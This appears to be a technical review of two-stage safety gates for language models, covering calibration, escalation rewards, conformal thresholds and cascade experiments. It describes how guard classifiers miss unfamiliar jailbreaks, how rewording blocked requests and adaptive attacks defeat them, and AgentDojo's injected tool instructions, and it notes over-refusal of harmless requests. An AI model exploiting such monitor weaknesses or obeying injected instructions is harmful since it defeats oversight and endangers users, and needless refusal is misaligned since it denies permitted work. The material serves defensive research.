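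With this score, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had to hand over 39% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to match the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary answer probabilities from a fine-tuned model, it had to hand over 90%. Only the small model had trained on the task, which makes the large model's accuracy easier to match. When the small model had trained on a different set of questions, the 39% rose to 70%.

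These markers record whether an answer is correct, which is the wrong target for a safety gate because a model can correctly explain how to make a nerve agent. Developers could use the same training method, but they would have to assign the markers according to whether the model should have answered.

Another approach, confidence tuning, changes the loss. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, start with a small model that has already learned its task and continue training with a loss they call Gatekeeper:

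α × (loss on correct predictions) + (1 − α) × (loss on wrong predictions)

The first part is cross-entropy, which rewards high confidence in correct predictions. The second measures how far the probabilities in a wrong prediction are from being equal across all options. In a gate with two verdicts, it pulls confidence in wrong verdicts towards 50%.

Low values of α made the model's confidence a much better guide to when to hand over, but lowered its own accuracy by sacrificing performance on harder cases. The lower accuracy adds to the fragility that Leitão and colleagues warned about in systems whose second stage may be unavailable. The method also assumes that the large model is right whenever the small one is, but on WildGuardMix the larger guard caught fewer harmful cases than the smaller one. Simply instructing language models to be less confident when uncertain did not reliably improve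 their handovers.

When a gate answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of that word is the obvious confidence score. A model that writes a longer answer produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word), and developers have to combine them. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes longer answers. Ten tokens at 0.99 each give 0.90, but a hundred give 0.37. Averaging their logarithms can hide a doubtful token in a long answer. If one token has a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.99, the averaged score is 0.79 for ten tokens and 0.97 for a hundred. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that both biases lead to poor handovers. A small learned rule that uses the whole range of token probabilities, including the lowest, gave the most consistent results.

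A model that works in many steps also has to learn when to hand over. Trying a handover at every step of every training task would require many extra runs. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) instead uses a "teacher" that reviews complete runs and marks a range of plausible handover steps, then fits the router to those ranges. On 274 simulated household tasks, the system solved 159, compared with 137 for handing over at a fixed step at similar cost. Handing over at a nearby step could work just as well in such tasks, but timing probably matters more in safety screening, because a conversation escalated one answer too late may already contain the dangerous instructions.

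### Rewards that cause too little or too much escalation

When escalation is an action the model can choose, such as a tool call, developers can train it by reinforcement learning. The reward determines how often the model escalates. Suppose a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model has a probability p of being right. If the model judges the request itself, it earns p on average. It therefore maximizes its reward by never escalating if escalation earns 0, and by always escalating if escalation earns 1.

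A better reward gives credit for escalation only when the second stage gets the case right, and subtracts a penalty c for every escalation. If the second stage is right with probability q and the first model with probability p, escalating earns q − c on average and answering directly earns p. The model therefore maximizes its reward by escalating when q − p > c, which is the optimal rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues from the previous section.

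Escalation is harder to train when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the model gets 1 point for each correct judgment. A model that calls everything harmless and never escalates then averages 0.9999 points per request. Even with a perfect second stage and an escalation penalty of only 0.001, escalating a request raises the expected reward only if the model has more than a 0.1% chance of misjudging it. Developers therefore have to penalize missed harmful requests far more than other errors, or train on a much higher share of harmful requests. If they reward escalating harmful requests without penalizing the escalation of harmless ones, the best policy is to escalate everything.

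The form of the penalty also matters. *Translate-R1* (2026) trains a model to call a translation tool only when it needs one. A fixed penalty per call discourages calls equally in languages the model can and can't handle. A more selective penalty applies only after several of the model's attempts at the same question have succeeded without the tool, so one lucky guess doesn't trigger it. A safety gate would need a strict version of this test, because a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time.

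Without such training, a model's escalation threshold is largely arbitrary. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment toxic. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act or escalate to a person, but did not mention how bad an error or an escalation would be. If an error is R times as bad as an escalation, Chow's rule is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting at an accuracy of about 53%, which is right if errors are about twice as bad as escalations. The smaller GPT-5-nano switched at 91%, which is right if errors are about eleven times as bad.

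Telling the models that an error costs four times as much as an escalation helped some of them. Qwen3.5-9B made the best choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length first. After fine-tuning on worked examples that calculate the expected cost, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. The fine-tuning taught it to apply a cost ratio, but not to recognize when it was likely to be wrong. The prompts still stated the likely accuracy, and when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the model invented figures and its score fell to about 84%.

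Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, address the second problem. They train a model to state its confidence with each answer, so that people can take over the cases where it is low, and compare three rewards:

- The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The second also subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which encourages calibration.
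- The third ranks all answers in a training batch by confidence and gives higher-ranked answers more weight. In a batch of four, the least confident answer gains or loses 0.25, depending on whether it is right, and the most confident gains or loses 2.08.

The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on the question set used for training. The confidence columns cover only questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong.

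| Reward | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy on the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.98 | 56% | 45.5% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.45 | 0.39 | 5% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.89 | 0.52 | 24% | 66.0% |

The version that best separated right answers from wrong ones was not the best calibrated. The ranking reward therefore suits an operator who sets a threshold by testing different values, but not one who relies on the cost formula in the previous section.

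Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions, choosing confidence thresholds meant to give at least 75% accuracy on the questions answered. The model trained with the ranking reward reached 78.9% on new questions, but it answered only 3% of them and would have left the rest to people. It got about 30 of 38 right, and the model trained with the calibration reward got about 13 of 18, which is too few answers to show which method is better. All three rewards also need an automatic way to check answers, and no such check exists for whether a request was harmful.

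### Measuring and correcting the scores

Besides ECE, developers often report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.0104 for a guard model on a test set in which about 60% of the prompts were violations. Like ECE, the Brier score hardly registers rare harms. On traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, a gate that gave every request a zero probability of harm would get 0.0001, about a hundred times better than the guard model's score. Measuring errors separately for harmful requests, or only for requests that score near the threshold, would be more informative.

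The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds of harm by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T of 2 changes a score of 0.03 to 0.15 and a score of 0.001 to 0.03. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the requests, so it can't help a gate that ranks them badly. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the model trained only on correctness, the model's confidence scores moved to between 0.38 and 0.62, but it didn't get better at selecting correct answers.

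Temperature scaling can make escalation worse if the threshold isn't adjusted. In the SafeRoute experiments, it lowered the uncertainty rule's F1 score for choosing which cases to escalate from 0.35 to 0.26. The ranking of cases didn't change, so the drop must come from a change in how many crossed the fixed threshold. Running times rose, which suggests that the rule sent more cases to the large model without benefit.

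Temperature scaling is also badly suited to rare harm. It only multiplies log-odds, so a score of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero, stays at 0.5 whatever T is. The developer therefore still has to apply Elkan's correction for the lower share of harmful requests in real traffic. And because a single T has to fit all the examples, the many easy requests can outweigh the few near a very low threshold.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve from scores to observed frequencies, as long as the curve never falls. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* uses it for some of its lightweight classifiers. At low scores, though, the curve depends on very few harmful examples, and if there are none, it assigns those requests a risk of zero. The paper also found that the lightweight classifiers confidently labeled as harmless 72% of attacks from sources absent from their training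 data, so those attacks never reached the next stage. Corrections fitted to familiar requests do little to prevent such errors.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The simplest way to set a threshold is to try many values on held-out data and keep the best. Chen does this with an extra penalty for false alarms and a limit on average delay. The chosen threshold may not work as well on new requests, particularly if few of the held-out examples are harmful.

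Conformal methods provide a guarantee, and they work even when the scores are badly calibrated. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use one called conformal risk control to set alarm thresholds for monitors that read a model's output as it appears. To limit a gate's misses, the operator scores n harmful requests that played no part in training and takes the highest threshold that satisfies

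(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

Suppose the operator has 500 harmful requests and allows a miss rate of up to 1%. Four misses give 5/501, or 0.998%, which is within the limit, but five give 6/501, which is too high. The operator therefore sorts the 500 scores and uses the fifth-lowest as the threshold. If the five lowest scores are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0011, 0.0017 and 0.0023, the gate escalates every request that scores 0.0023 or more.

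This works because a new harmful request from the same source as the other 500 is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5/501. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new request. Because of it, guaranteeing a 1% miss rate takes at least 99 harmful examples, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes at least 999.

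The 1% limit on the miss rate holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With a single sample of 500, there is a 44% chance that the gate's true miss rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits this chance. To be 95% sure of a miss rate of at most 1%, the operator in the example would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.0009, and accept more false alarms.

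The percentage can also be a share of different totals. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents that operate phones, limits harmful executed actions as a share of all actions. A 1% limit of that kind would be useless for screening traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, because a gate that escalated nothing would meet it. To limit the share of harmful requests that the gate misses, the operator has to calibrate on harmful requests alone.

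Even then, a threshold that meets the overall limit can have a much higher miss rate in a small category. If 450 of the 500 examples concern fraud and 50 concern biological weapons, all four permitted misses could be weapons requests, a miss rate of 8% in that category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each category of input to an agent's tools, and pools high-risk categories that have too few examples. Pooling is necessary because 50 examples can't support a guarantee below 1/51, or about 2%.

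**False alarms.** A limit on misses doesn't limit false alarms. If the gate separates harmful from harmless requests poorly, the fifth-lowest harmful score may be lower than the scores of most ordinary traffic, and the gate will then escalate most of that traffic. Schirmer and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate instead, and the share of harmful outputs caught then depended on how well the classifier separated harmful from harmless. A classifier trained for the task caught almost all harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general guard model caught less than 80% in another.

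**When future requests differ.** The argument about 501 equally likely places requires the examples and the new request to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. *CARE* (2026), which applies the same theorem to medical summaries, states this condition. The condition fails when users find new ways to disguise requests. Suppose a fifth of future harmful requests use a disguise absent from the sample, and half of those score below the threshold. If the other requests are still missed at a rate of 1%, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, even though the operator followed the procedure correctly.

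A sample of known harmful requests can be unrepresentative even if users find no new ways to disguise them. Operators mostly learn about harmful requests from existing checks, so a sample taken from their records will contain too few of the requests that look harmless to such checks. A threshold set at the sample's fifth-lowest score will then be too high, and the gate will miss more than 1% of harmful requests from the first day.

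## Experiments with two-stage safety checks

Researchers test two-stage safety checks by running a check that uses little compute and a stronger one on the same labelled requests, then comparing the combination with each check alone. In most of these experiments, the first check escalates requests with mid-range scores, where it is least certain. Some designs instead escalate every request that scores high enough, including those with scores near 1. The choice of rule affects which harmful requests get through.

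### Probes in front of a language model

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, and used a separate language model as the second stage. Their system sends the second stage the k% of conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two stages' scores for those conversations. The operator chooses k to fit a computing budget. Across a range of budgets, the cascade separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations better than either stage alone. It did so even when the second stage was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model that was less accurate than the probe. The two stages made different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancelled some of them.

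The rule of sending the 10% of requests nearest the median probe score to the second stage would have to change for real traffic. Half of the conversations in the test sets are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the median request would be ordinary, and the rule would send routine questions to the second stage and leave every suspicious one to the probe alone. An operator would have to centre the band on the decision threshold instead.

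In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to detect requests for cyberattack help, which closely resemble legitimate questions about defending computer systems. Their first stage is a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their second is a language model prompted to classify the request. The cascade allows requests that the probe scores below a fixed lower threshold, flags those above a fixed upper one, and sends the rest to the language model.

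The cascade had a lower error than either stage alone when it escalated 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars are wide. The error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on requests unrelated to hacking, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses. But Kramár and colleagues also report a lower miss rate than Gemini alone while using Gemini on less than 10% of requests. One version of the cascade did better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

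*Beyond Linear Probes* uses a single classifier that can extend its own calculation instead of calling a second model. It starts as an ordinary linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It can then add terms based on products of two activations, then three, and so on up to five. Training adds each set of terms in turn and keeps the earlier weights fixed, so the running total is a usable classifier after any set. After each set, the system converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 and continues only if the score lies between τ and 1 − τ.

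On WildGuardMix, stopping early often gave about the same F1 score as computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. But across four language models, even the full classifier's F1 was only 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. All the terms use the same activations, so the later ones can only weigh the same information differently.

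### Small text classifiers in front of larger ones

GuardChain, the pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, has three stages. A filter first looks for fixed text patterns typical of attacks. LightGBM, a fast classifier built from decision trees, then scores the prompt based on its words and characters. If the score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small language model trained to recognize jailbreaks.

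On prompts from familiar sources, the full pipeline had an F1 of 0.911, lower than LightGBM alone (0.968) or Mamba alone (0.960). The pattern filter caused the drop, since adding it to LightGBM without Mamba lowered F1 to 0.909. The filter decided about 18% of prompts, and no later stage could correct its errors. Mamba received only 1.9% of prompts, too few to make much difference. It could have helped more, because only 23% of errors overlapped between Mamba and another word-based classifier.

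The pipeline did much worse on attacks from five new sources. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar language contains little evidence of harm and gets a low score. This problem, which the study calls confident miscalibration, causes the confident misses mentioned in the previous section. The study counts 2,307 such misses among the 3,196 new attacks. Mamba recovered 397 of them, so about 1,910 attacks (60%) got through the whole pipeline. Narrowing the band to 0.45–0.55 lowered F1 from 0.573 to 0.478.

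Mamba alone had an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources. This isn't strong evidence for escalating more, because the test set contains only 100 harmless prompts, and a classifier that labeled every prompt an attack would get 0.985. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100. It clearly catches more of the new attacks than LightGBM does, but the test doesn't measure whether users would tolerate its false alarms.

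*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested a much wider band. Its gate has 147 million parameters, and its second stage, YuFeng-XGuard, has eight billion. The gate escalates whenever its confidence is below a threshold, also written τ. The paper tested the pair on PolyGuard, a multilingual collection of labelled prompts and responses.

The table compares the two cascades by F1. For GuardChain, "gate" means the pattern filter and LightGBM together.

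| Test | Share escalated | Gate alone | Second stage alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardChain, familiar sources | 1.9% | 0.909 | 0.960 | 0.911 |
| GuardChain, familiar sources with scrambled spelling | 3.8% | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| GuardChain, new sources | 20.3% | 0.435 | 0.981 | 0.573 |
| GLiNER Guard, prompts, τ = 0.95 | 43% | 0.662 | 0.858 | 0.774 |
| GLiNER Guard, prompts, τ = 0.99 | 62% | 0.662 | 0.858 | 0.811 |
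| GLiNER Guard, responses, τ = 0.95 | 35% | 0.491 | 0.792 | 0.650 |
| GLiNER Guard, responses, τ = 0.99 | 58% | 0.491 | 0.792 | 0.702 |

Escalating 62% of prompts achieved about 76% of the improvement available from the second stage. Escalating the same share at random would have achieved very roughly 62%, so the gate's confidence helped only modestly in choosing which prompts to escalate. The remaining 4.7-point gap comes from the other 38% of prompts, on which the gate was at least 99% confident but sometimes wrong.

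The time savings also disappear at this setting. When handling one request at a time, the gate took 0.020 seconds and XGuard took 0.051. A cascade that runs the gate on every prompt and XGuard on 62% of them therefore averages about 0.052 seconds, no faster than running XGuard on every prompt. The cascade might still save computation on a busy server, where the gate can process many requests together.

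### A route for requests that need no expert

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built RouteGuard, a system whose second stage consists of five specialist classifiers covering the safety of AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. The gate is a language model that reads the conversation and lists the specialists that should check it. It can list several or none. Mo and colleagues call an empty list the null route, and it means the conversation is treated as safe without a specialist check.

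RouteGuard labels each training conversation with a list of the specialists for the harm categories that apply to it. A harmless conversation gets an empty list, and one about hacking gets the cybersecurity specialist, whether or not that specialist would judge it correctly. The gate therefore learns to escalate harmful conversations even if the specialists tend to miss them, which is useful if the operator later improves the specialists. SafeRoute instead trains its gate to predict when the second stage will correct the first.

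The tests used GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine earlier datasets. The largest version of RouteGuard had an F1 of 91.48% at separating safe from unsafe samples, compared with 91.38% for the best single guard that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. On two sources held out of training, the F1 scores were 66.33% and 66.11%. Specialists helped more with naming the type of harm, where F1 on the held-out sources was 53.0%, compared with 46.4% for the best single guard.

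RouteGuard's first check takes substantial compute, since its best gate has eight billion parameters and each specialist has only 0.6 billion. With a gate of 0.6 billion parameters, F1 for safe versus unsafe fell to 88.67%, below the 89.81% of a single guard of that size. The gate matters this much because the specialists can only withdraw its alarms and cannot flag unsafe content that it missed.

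### Escalating uncertain or high-scoring requests

RouteGuard escalates everything its gate classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar rule for Anthropic's models, with a first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. The other experiments above escalate only when the gate's score falls within an uncertainty band, and use the gate's classification as final when the score is above or below that band.

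There is little direct evidence on which rule is better. McKenzie and colleagues tried selecting conversations from the top or bottom of the score range and found that selecting around the median worked most consistently. But their test sets are balanced and their main measure rewards better ranking anywhere in the range, so extra computation helps most near the middle, where the two classes overlap. The result may not apply to an operator looking for rare, serious harm, who has different priorities.

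An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a gate scores 100 harmful requests and 1,000,000 harmless ones as follows.

| Gate's score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 or more | 40 | 500 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 to 0.35 | 30 | 47,500 |
| Below 0.02 | 10 | 950,000 |

As in the earlier worked example, the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

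| Rule | Requests escalated | Harmful requests that the gate allows | Harmful requests that the second stage allows | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate from 0.35 to 0.65, block anything higher | 2,020 | 40 | 2 | 520 |
| Escalate everything from 0.02 up | 50,090 | 10 | 9 | 500 |
| Escalate from 0.02 to 0.65, block anything higher | 49,550 | 10 | 5 | 995 |

The narrow band misses 40 harmful requests because the gate scores them as probably harmless. These are the misses that GuardChain had with new attacks. Escalating every request that scores 0.02 or higher sends 30 of them to the second stage, but it also sends the 40 most obvious harmful requests, four of which the second stage wrongly clears. However, it gives harmless requests with very high scores a second check, whereas the narrow band blocks them immediately.

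The last rule in the table, the two-threshold policy from the theory section, is also a band, but a lopsided one that extends much further towards low scores. Compared with escalating every request that scores 0.02 or higher, it stops four more harmful requests and blocks 495 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if answering one harmful request is worse than blocking about 124 harmless ones, ignoring the small difference in computation.

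The term "uncertainty band" covers rules with very different results. Most of the difference in missed harmful requests comes from the lower edge. In the example, moving it from 0.35 to 0.02 stops 27 more harmful requests but adds about 47,500 checks. A symmetric band ties the lower edge to the upper one, even though errors on the two sides have very unequal consequences. None of the rules catches the ten harmful requests that score below 0.02.

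### People as the second stage

Human reviewers are much more expensive than a second classifier, so studies of human review mostly try to reduce the number of cases people have to see. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation. A language model first labels a text or video as breaking a rule or not. A small statistical model (the "meta-model") then estimates the chance that the label is correct and sends the case to a person if that chance is too low.

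The meta-model uses the probabilities of the possible labels, the language model's stated confidence, and two answers the language model can give when the evidence is insufficient or the rule is unclear. These answers separate the two kinds of doubt illustrated by the venom question and the joke in the theory section. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and rewriting the policy when a rule is unclear.

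On a set of English texts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, the best simple confidence rule escalated 331 of about 900 cases (37%) to reviewers. The meta-model escalated fewer than half as many, 148 (16%), but the reported F1 scores imply that it also caught fewer of the language model's 135 errors, about 100 compared with about 113 for the simple rule.

The trade-off was much worse for safety in one of the video tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the meta-model cut escalations from 90 to 20, and the study reports that cost fell by 22%. But by the same calculation, the number of errors that reached a reviewer fell from about 30 of 45 to about eight.

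The savings depend on the study's cost estimates. Bachar and colleagues estimate that a review costs 64% as much as an uncaught error, which they value by the customers a business would lose, so a review pays for itself only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Their cost formula also counts the benefit of review twice, because it charges for every error that gets through and then subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. If the benefit is counted once, the 148 reviews that the meta-model triggers for GPT-4o-mini's labels cost as much as about 95 uncaught errors and catch about 100. Reviews under the simple confidence rule cost as much as 212 errors and catch 113. The meta-model is therefore far more efficient than the confidence rule, but only slightly cheaper than having no reviewers.

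These prices would make no sense for weapons requests. The meta-model could still help rank the cases, but the threshold would have to be set much more cautiously.

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested human escalation on 500 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to write more when they are likely to be wrong, so the problems with the longest reasoning were sent to a person. For Qwen3 235B, sending 7.5% of problems to a person reduced the error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when 20% were sent, but the method did not help OpenAI's o3. Reasoning length measures the difficulty of a request rather than its risk.

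Another experiment put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model to save time. The faster model could answer a problem, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to a person. When it handled 60% of problems without the reasoning model, the average delay fell by nearly 40%. But with DeepSeek R1 as the reasoning model, average accuracy on the problems not sent to a person fell from 96% to 91%.

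The delay fell by less than the reasoning model's usual speed would suggest, because the faster model had answered many of the easy problems and the harder ones that remained took the reasoning model longer. Human reviewers would probably also take longer on the cases a gate sends them, so an operator who times them on ordinary cases would underestimate how long they need.

Neither study had people review the escalated cases. Bachar and colleagues count every escalated error as caught, and Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers "instantly and perfectly". Mistakes by the expert would reduce the benefit of the handover. Qwen3 made 14 errors on the 500 problems. After it handed about 38 problems to the expert, about five errors remained among the 462 or so that it still answered. If the expert got a tenth of its problems wrong, the whole system would make about nine errors. If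 the expert got a quarter wrong, the system would make about 14, as many as Qwen3 made without the handover. Zellinger and Thomson point out that what matters is the expert's error rate on the difficult problems, which is likely to be higher than on problems in general.

Time is a bigger obstacle in safety screening. In the first section's worked example, the gate escalates 50,090 of a million requests. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, and few users would wait for the result. Only 95 of these requests are harmful, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time. An operator would therefore need to measure how many harmful requests the reviewers catch, because overall accuracy would be high even if they caught none.

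### What fixed test sets leave out

The share of requests that a gate escalates on a benchmark is a poor predictor of the share it will escalate in use. GuardChain's band escalated 1.9% of familiar jailbreak prompts but 99.5% of the examples in a test on toxic comments, because the classifier for that task had a decision threshold far from 0.5. The mix of cases also differs from real traffic. Attacks make up more than half of GuardChain's familiar prompts and 97% of its prompts from new sources.

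Benchmark designers also tend to remove the cases where escalation is most useful. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 and those with low-confidence ratings. This makes the labels more reliable, and human reviewers mostly agreed with them. But it leaves out many conversations like the venom question, on which careful judges might disagree.

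Three language models labelled every sample in GuardZoo. They disagreed on 12,327 samples (38%), which stayed in the benchmark with labels decided by people. Mo and colleagues accepted the label without human review when all three models agreed. If all three make the same mistake, a harmful request can enter the benchmark with a "safe" label, and a gate that lets it through is scored as correct. Having people label a random subset of the unanimous cases would show how often this happens.

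In every experiment with an automated second stage, both stages judged the same request or conversation. These experiments therefore measure the benefit of a better or different judge, but not the benefit of letting the second stage see earlier conversations or the account's history. A benchmark could measure that benefit by including linked conversations and letting only the second stage read them.

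A fixed test set also gives each attack only one attempt, while a real user can reword a blocked request and try again. If a cascade lets through 10% of attacks and each new wording had an independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some users would learn from each refusal and do better, while others would keep repeating an idea that the checks detect. Kramár and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the defence, and their probes and cascades did not significantly reduce the success rate of those attacks.

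## Tests on kinds of request the router was not trained on

Most of the experiments described so far drew training and test requests from the same sources, but the requests that a deployed system receives keep changing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the guardrail deployed by Sangfor, a security company, fails most often on new jailbreak techniques and on categories of harm that its training didn't cover, such as requests for help with gambling operations. Researchers can imitate such changes by leaving a whole category out of training, for instance by training a classifier on requests about fraud and hate speech and testing it on requests about weapons.

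*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses held-out categories to test whether a router that chooses which model answers each request causes less harm than always using the model that looked safest in training.

### Two baselines

That fixed model is the fair baseline because an operator can choose it before seeing any test results. Some evaluations instead use a hindsight baseline, the fixed model that causes the least harm on the test requests. LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for routers, also picks its best single model in hindsight, although it scores routers only on requests left out of their training.

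Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 5% of the training requests and model B to 8%, but on a new category A's rate is 20% and B's is 10%. The honest baseline is A, which did better on the training requests, and the hindsight baseline is B, which did better on the new category. A router with a harm rate of 15% on the new category does better than A and worse than B, but an operator without the router would have deployed A.

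Bhatti and Vaddina's main data are the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, taken from HELM Safety, a public collection of model results. They counted a response as harmful if either of two automated judges did. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a request's words whether the model's response would be harmful. The router chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. They tested it with random pools of two, three and five models and with all 44. They first split the requests between training and testing at random, then held out whole categories from training.

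The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.856 when the data was split at random and 0.651 when whole categories of request were held out of training. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a request that drew a harmful response from a model than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that has seen other copyright requests, for example, can learn which models tend to reproduce protected text, but that knowledge is of little use for weapons requests. An operator could rely on such knowledge if its users never raised new subjects.

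### How the baseline reverses the verdict

Under random splits, the hindsight baseline's harm rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower than the honest baseline's, depending on pool size. With categories held out, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. The table gives harm rates from a separate run with held-out categories. That run drew its own pools, so its gap is slightly smaller for two models.

| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Router | Router against hindsight | Router against honest |
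|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 3.6 points worse | 0.7 points better |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 7.3 points worse | 2.4 points better |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 8.2 points worse | 3.1 points better |

In the last row, even a perfect router could only tie with the hindsight baseline, because the baseline allowed a different model for each held-out set of requests, and for every set, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful responses.

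For pairs of models, the gap equals the share of cases in which training picks the wrong model, multiplied by the difference in harm when it does. Under random splits, training picked the wrong model 6% of the time, and harm was 4 points higher in those cases. When categories were held out, these figures rose to 21% and 20 points.

Bhatti and Vaddina also derive an upper bound on the expected gap. With k models, m training requests and n test requests, all drawn independently, the gap is at most

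√(log k / 2n) + √(log k / 2m) + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest change in any model's expected harm rate between training and test. The first two terms cover luck in small samples, and only Δ depends on shift. The bound is loose. With two models, 314 training requests and 79 test requests, the first two terms allow a gap of almost 10 points, compared with the 0.3 measured under random splits.

### Why the tuned router serves one model

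The router's advantage over the honest baseline doesn't come from matching models to requests. Before choosing a model, the router scores each one as

λ × (predicted risk on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted risk)

The router relies entirely on its prediction for the request at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it ignores the request and always picks the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using only the training categories. When they held categories out, they got λ = 0 in every fold for pools of three, five and 44 models, and in four of five folds for pairs.

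The tuned router used more than one model on a set of held-out requests in only 0.5% of the sampled pairs and in none of the larger pools. Its small average advantage came from choosing the fixed model by average predicted harm instead of observed harm, and the median difference from the honest baseline was zero. Under random splits, the router used several models in 59% to 100% of draws and beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing by request can therefore work when new requests resemble the training requests.

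When categories were held out, a perfect router would have reduced harm by about 8 points for pairs of models, but the signal was too weak for the router to achieve this. In simulations with artificial predictions, a router that relied fully on the predictions needed an AUROC of about 0.79 to match the honest baseline with two models, and 0.68 with 44 models. Replacing the word-based features with those of an eight-billion-parameter text model raised the measured AUROC only to 0.690.

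Routing was also least useful on the most dangerous requests. Bhatti and Vaddina grouped the requests by how many models had answered them harmfully. Departing from the honest baseline's model raised harm by an average of 0.7 points in the group where 8% of responses were harmful, and by 33 points in the group where 57% were. Part of this trend is automatic, because a router is more likely to pick a model that answers harmfully when most models do, but the trend remained after they divided the increases by each group's harm rate.

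Always using the model with the lowest harm rate has a drawback too. Of the 44 models, that one refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and a comparison based only on harm does not count those refusals.

### Cheap models and escalation

Bhatti and Vaddina tested cascades on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools such as email while an attacker hides instructions in what the tools return. Each cascade sent a request to a cheap model, or to the honest baseline's model if the predicted risk was high enough. Bhatti and Vaddina compared 96 cascades with the best mixtures of fixed models at the same planned budget.

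Sixteen cascades caused less harm than the mixtures, by at most 0.47 points, and six of those exceeded the mixtures' cost in practice. Thirteen of the 16 also completed at least 70% of the users' tasks. To find out what escalation contributed to these 13, Bhatti and Vaddina ran each cheap model without it:

| Cheap model | Cascades | Harm without escalation | Harm with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
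| Meta-SecAlign, trained to resist injected instructions | 12 | 0% | 0.27% |
| Command-R-plus | 1 | 5.94% | 0.27% |

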